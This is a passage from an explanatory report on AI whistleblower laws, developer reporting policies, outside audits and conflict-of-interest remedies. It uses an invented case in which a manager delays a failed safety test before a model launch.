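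Since August 2, 2026, the directive has covered reports of violations of the EU AI Act. It also protects some people who go public, such as someone who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. California's act has no such rule. But the directive is narrower than California's act in one respect, because it covers breaches of EU law and not every dangerous test result. An evaluator in San Francisco could report to Europe's AI Office, but it is doubtful that the directive would help her keep an American job.

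### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law and the danger fell far short of 50 deaths. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill also covers security flaws that could let someone obtain the technology without authorisation. An employee could report weak protection of a model's weights before anyone exploited it.

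Sayidali and colleagues defend the wording by noting that the law for federal employees has used it for decades and that courts applying it haven't required a catastrophe. They apply the wording to the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, current law might not have protected her, because the warning might not have concerned a violation.

One objection is that a broad right to report could expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that the trade-off is real but argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than California law does while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. The bill's focus on reports inside the company, to regulators and to Congress supports that view, since none of these requires an employee to publish anything.

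AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, supports the bill. Its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) praises the protection for internal reports and the ban on advance agreements to arbitrate, but asks Congress to close several gaps. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also co-wrote Sayidali's article, which asks Congress to state that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation. Otherwise, a court might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value.

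The bill offers no reward for reporting. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that an AI employee may still have rights under the Dodd-Frank Act if the company has broken securities law. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC can pay her 10–30% of the money it collects in a large case. To be protected against retaliation under that act, she must report to the SEC, not just to her manager, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018).

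In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

### What developers promise their own staff

Developers can offer more than the law requires. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press coverage of its exit agreements. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, employees can use the whistleblowing policy to report violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate them.

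Anthropic published some of its reporting rules in the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board on substantive cases. A report about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors.

Anthropic's rule was clearer about who would receive a report, but it gave an important role to someone who also approved the company's risk assessments. OpenAI's hotline lets staff bypass their direct manager, but it helps only if its operators can reach someone who can delay a launch. Neither company promised its staff that the board would be told about a failed test within a set number of days.

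### Who hires the outside reviewer

An outside reviewer doesn't depend on one employee's willingness to speak up. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer hires the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

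Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor still has a reason to please the developer, which can hire someone else the following year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment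 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI company's safety procedures. But Illinois could adopt the same approach by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from developers.

California has chosen voluntary reviews. In 2026 the Legislature passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (MLex, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has signed both, as Ramos reported for KION. The state has until January 1, 2029, to open the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. The Office of Senator McNerney describes the system as voluntary, so a developer can decide whether to have a review, and would presumably choose and pay the reviewer. Who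 sees the result will depend on the detailed rules and on each contract.

In a smaller experiment starting in July 2027, Connecticut may approve up to five organisations to check whether AI systems meet safety benchmarks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

Embedded evaluators could act much faster than an annual auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. When such a promise is voluntary, the developer decides whom to admit, and the contract determines who pays, what the evaluators can see and whether they may publish. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission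 to return.

The most valuable terms would let evaluators read raw test results, speak to staff without a manager present and contact the board directly. An evaluator who sees just the reports that managers have approved would learn only that a test was "under review".

Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". No court can enforce the accord, so each company will presumably hire and pay its own auditor. The committee could matter more than the auditor for a finding made shortly before launch, because directors can meet within a day. The committee would need its own source of information, or executives would decide what it heard.

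### Taking the conflict away

A developer could also change who decides and what they gain. The simplest remedy is recusal, in which a person with a stake in a decision leaves it to someone else. For example, the developer could bar the manager who approved the safety plan from deciding whether a failed test of that plan needs more review. Recusal works less well when the conflict comes from owning shares, because the manager's replacement probably owns shares too. At a small developer, the replacement may also know much less about the test.

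Disclosing holdings is easier. Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must disclose certain financial interests of the researchers who tested it. These include pay that depends on the study's outcome, more than $50,000 of shares in the study's sponsor if it is publicly traded, and any ownership stake if it is private. The FDA can then audit the data, ask for another study or refuse to rely on the results.

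The rule's record is poor. In 2009, the health department's inspector general found that 42% of the approved applications it reviewed lacked some of the required financial information, and that the FDA had not documented any review of it for 31% of them. Only 1% of researchers had disclosed an interest. At an AI developer, by contrast, almost every safety employee would disclose shares, so the useful disclosures would be more specific, such as a launch bonus or a share sale scheduled for next month.

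The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets selected Boeing employees approve work on its behalf while Boeing pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found that at least four of these employees knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software. None of them told the FAA. Two crashes involving that software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

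Congress responded in 2020 with stronger rules against interfering with these employees, and Boeing reorganised their management. An expert panel reported in 2024 that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and layoffs. A separate reporting line at an AI developer likewise does little to protect an evaluator if the launch manager can still influence her pay.

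Deferred pay gives a manager a reason to worry about what will come out later. Suppose reporting the failed test would cost him $200,000 in share value, and he would lose a $300,000 deferred bonus if the company discovered that he had hidden it. If he considered only his own money, he would report the test when he thought the chance of discovery was above about 67%. If the deferred bonus were $1 million, that threshold would fall to 20%.

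Companies listed on American exchanges must recover some bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. That rule covers pay based on financial results, so a hidden safety test wouldn't normally trigger it, and it doesn't apply to the manager, who isn't an executive. A developer could write a broader rule that covers managers and concealed safety findings. But the power to take pay back could frighten whistleblowers, as OpenAI's exit agreements did, so independent directors should decide when to use it.

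The developer could also stop paying safety staff and their managers for meeting a launch date, and let someone outside the launch team set their pay. This would remove a direct reward for hiding a result for ten days, at little cost to the company, though their shares would still give them an incentive to hide it.

### Which routes would have worked in time

In the invented case, the manager marks the result "under review" on a Friday, and the launch is ten days later, on a Monday. For this example, the dangerous answers concern a biological weapon, the developer is large and in California, and the evaluator reports the problem that same Friday.

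| Route | Can the manager block it? | Would the board hear before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator waits for her manager | Yes | No |
| She tells the head of safety | No, but he could argue for delay | Possibly, if the head of safety acts or reports upward |
| She uses California's anonymous channel | Not directly, though he could guess who she is | Only if someone passes the report on early or the quarterly report happens to be due |
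| She tells the attorney general | No | Only if the state contacts the company quickly |
| An annual auditor reviews the company | He might withhold the record | Almost certainly not |
| An embedded evaluator sees raw results and can contact directors | Only by hiding the result from the evaluator | Probably |
| A rule sends results above the limit to a board committee within two working days | Only by breaking the rule | Yes, if staff follow it |

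If quarterly reports are 91 days apart and timed independently of the launch schedule, there is about an 11% chance that one falls within those ten days. The monthly update wouldn't help much either, because it goes to the evaluator, who already knows the result.

Her best immediate option is to go to the head of safety, which the law lets her do without the manager's permission. This could still fail if the head of safety also has a stake in the launch. Under the two-day rule, the committee would receive the result by Tuesday, six days before the launch.

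The developer could make the rule harder to break by having its testing software automatically send the committee any score above the limit. The directors would sometimes receive false alarms, but even the earlier example of 1,000 tests produced only about 12 alarms. In the invented case, the trials finished on the Monday of the week the manager marked the result "under review". The directors would have received the score that day, before the evaluator read it on Wednesday and told her manager on Thursday.
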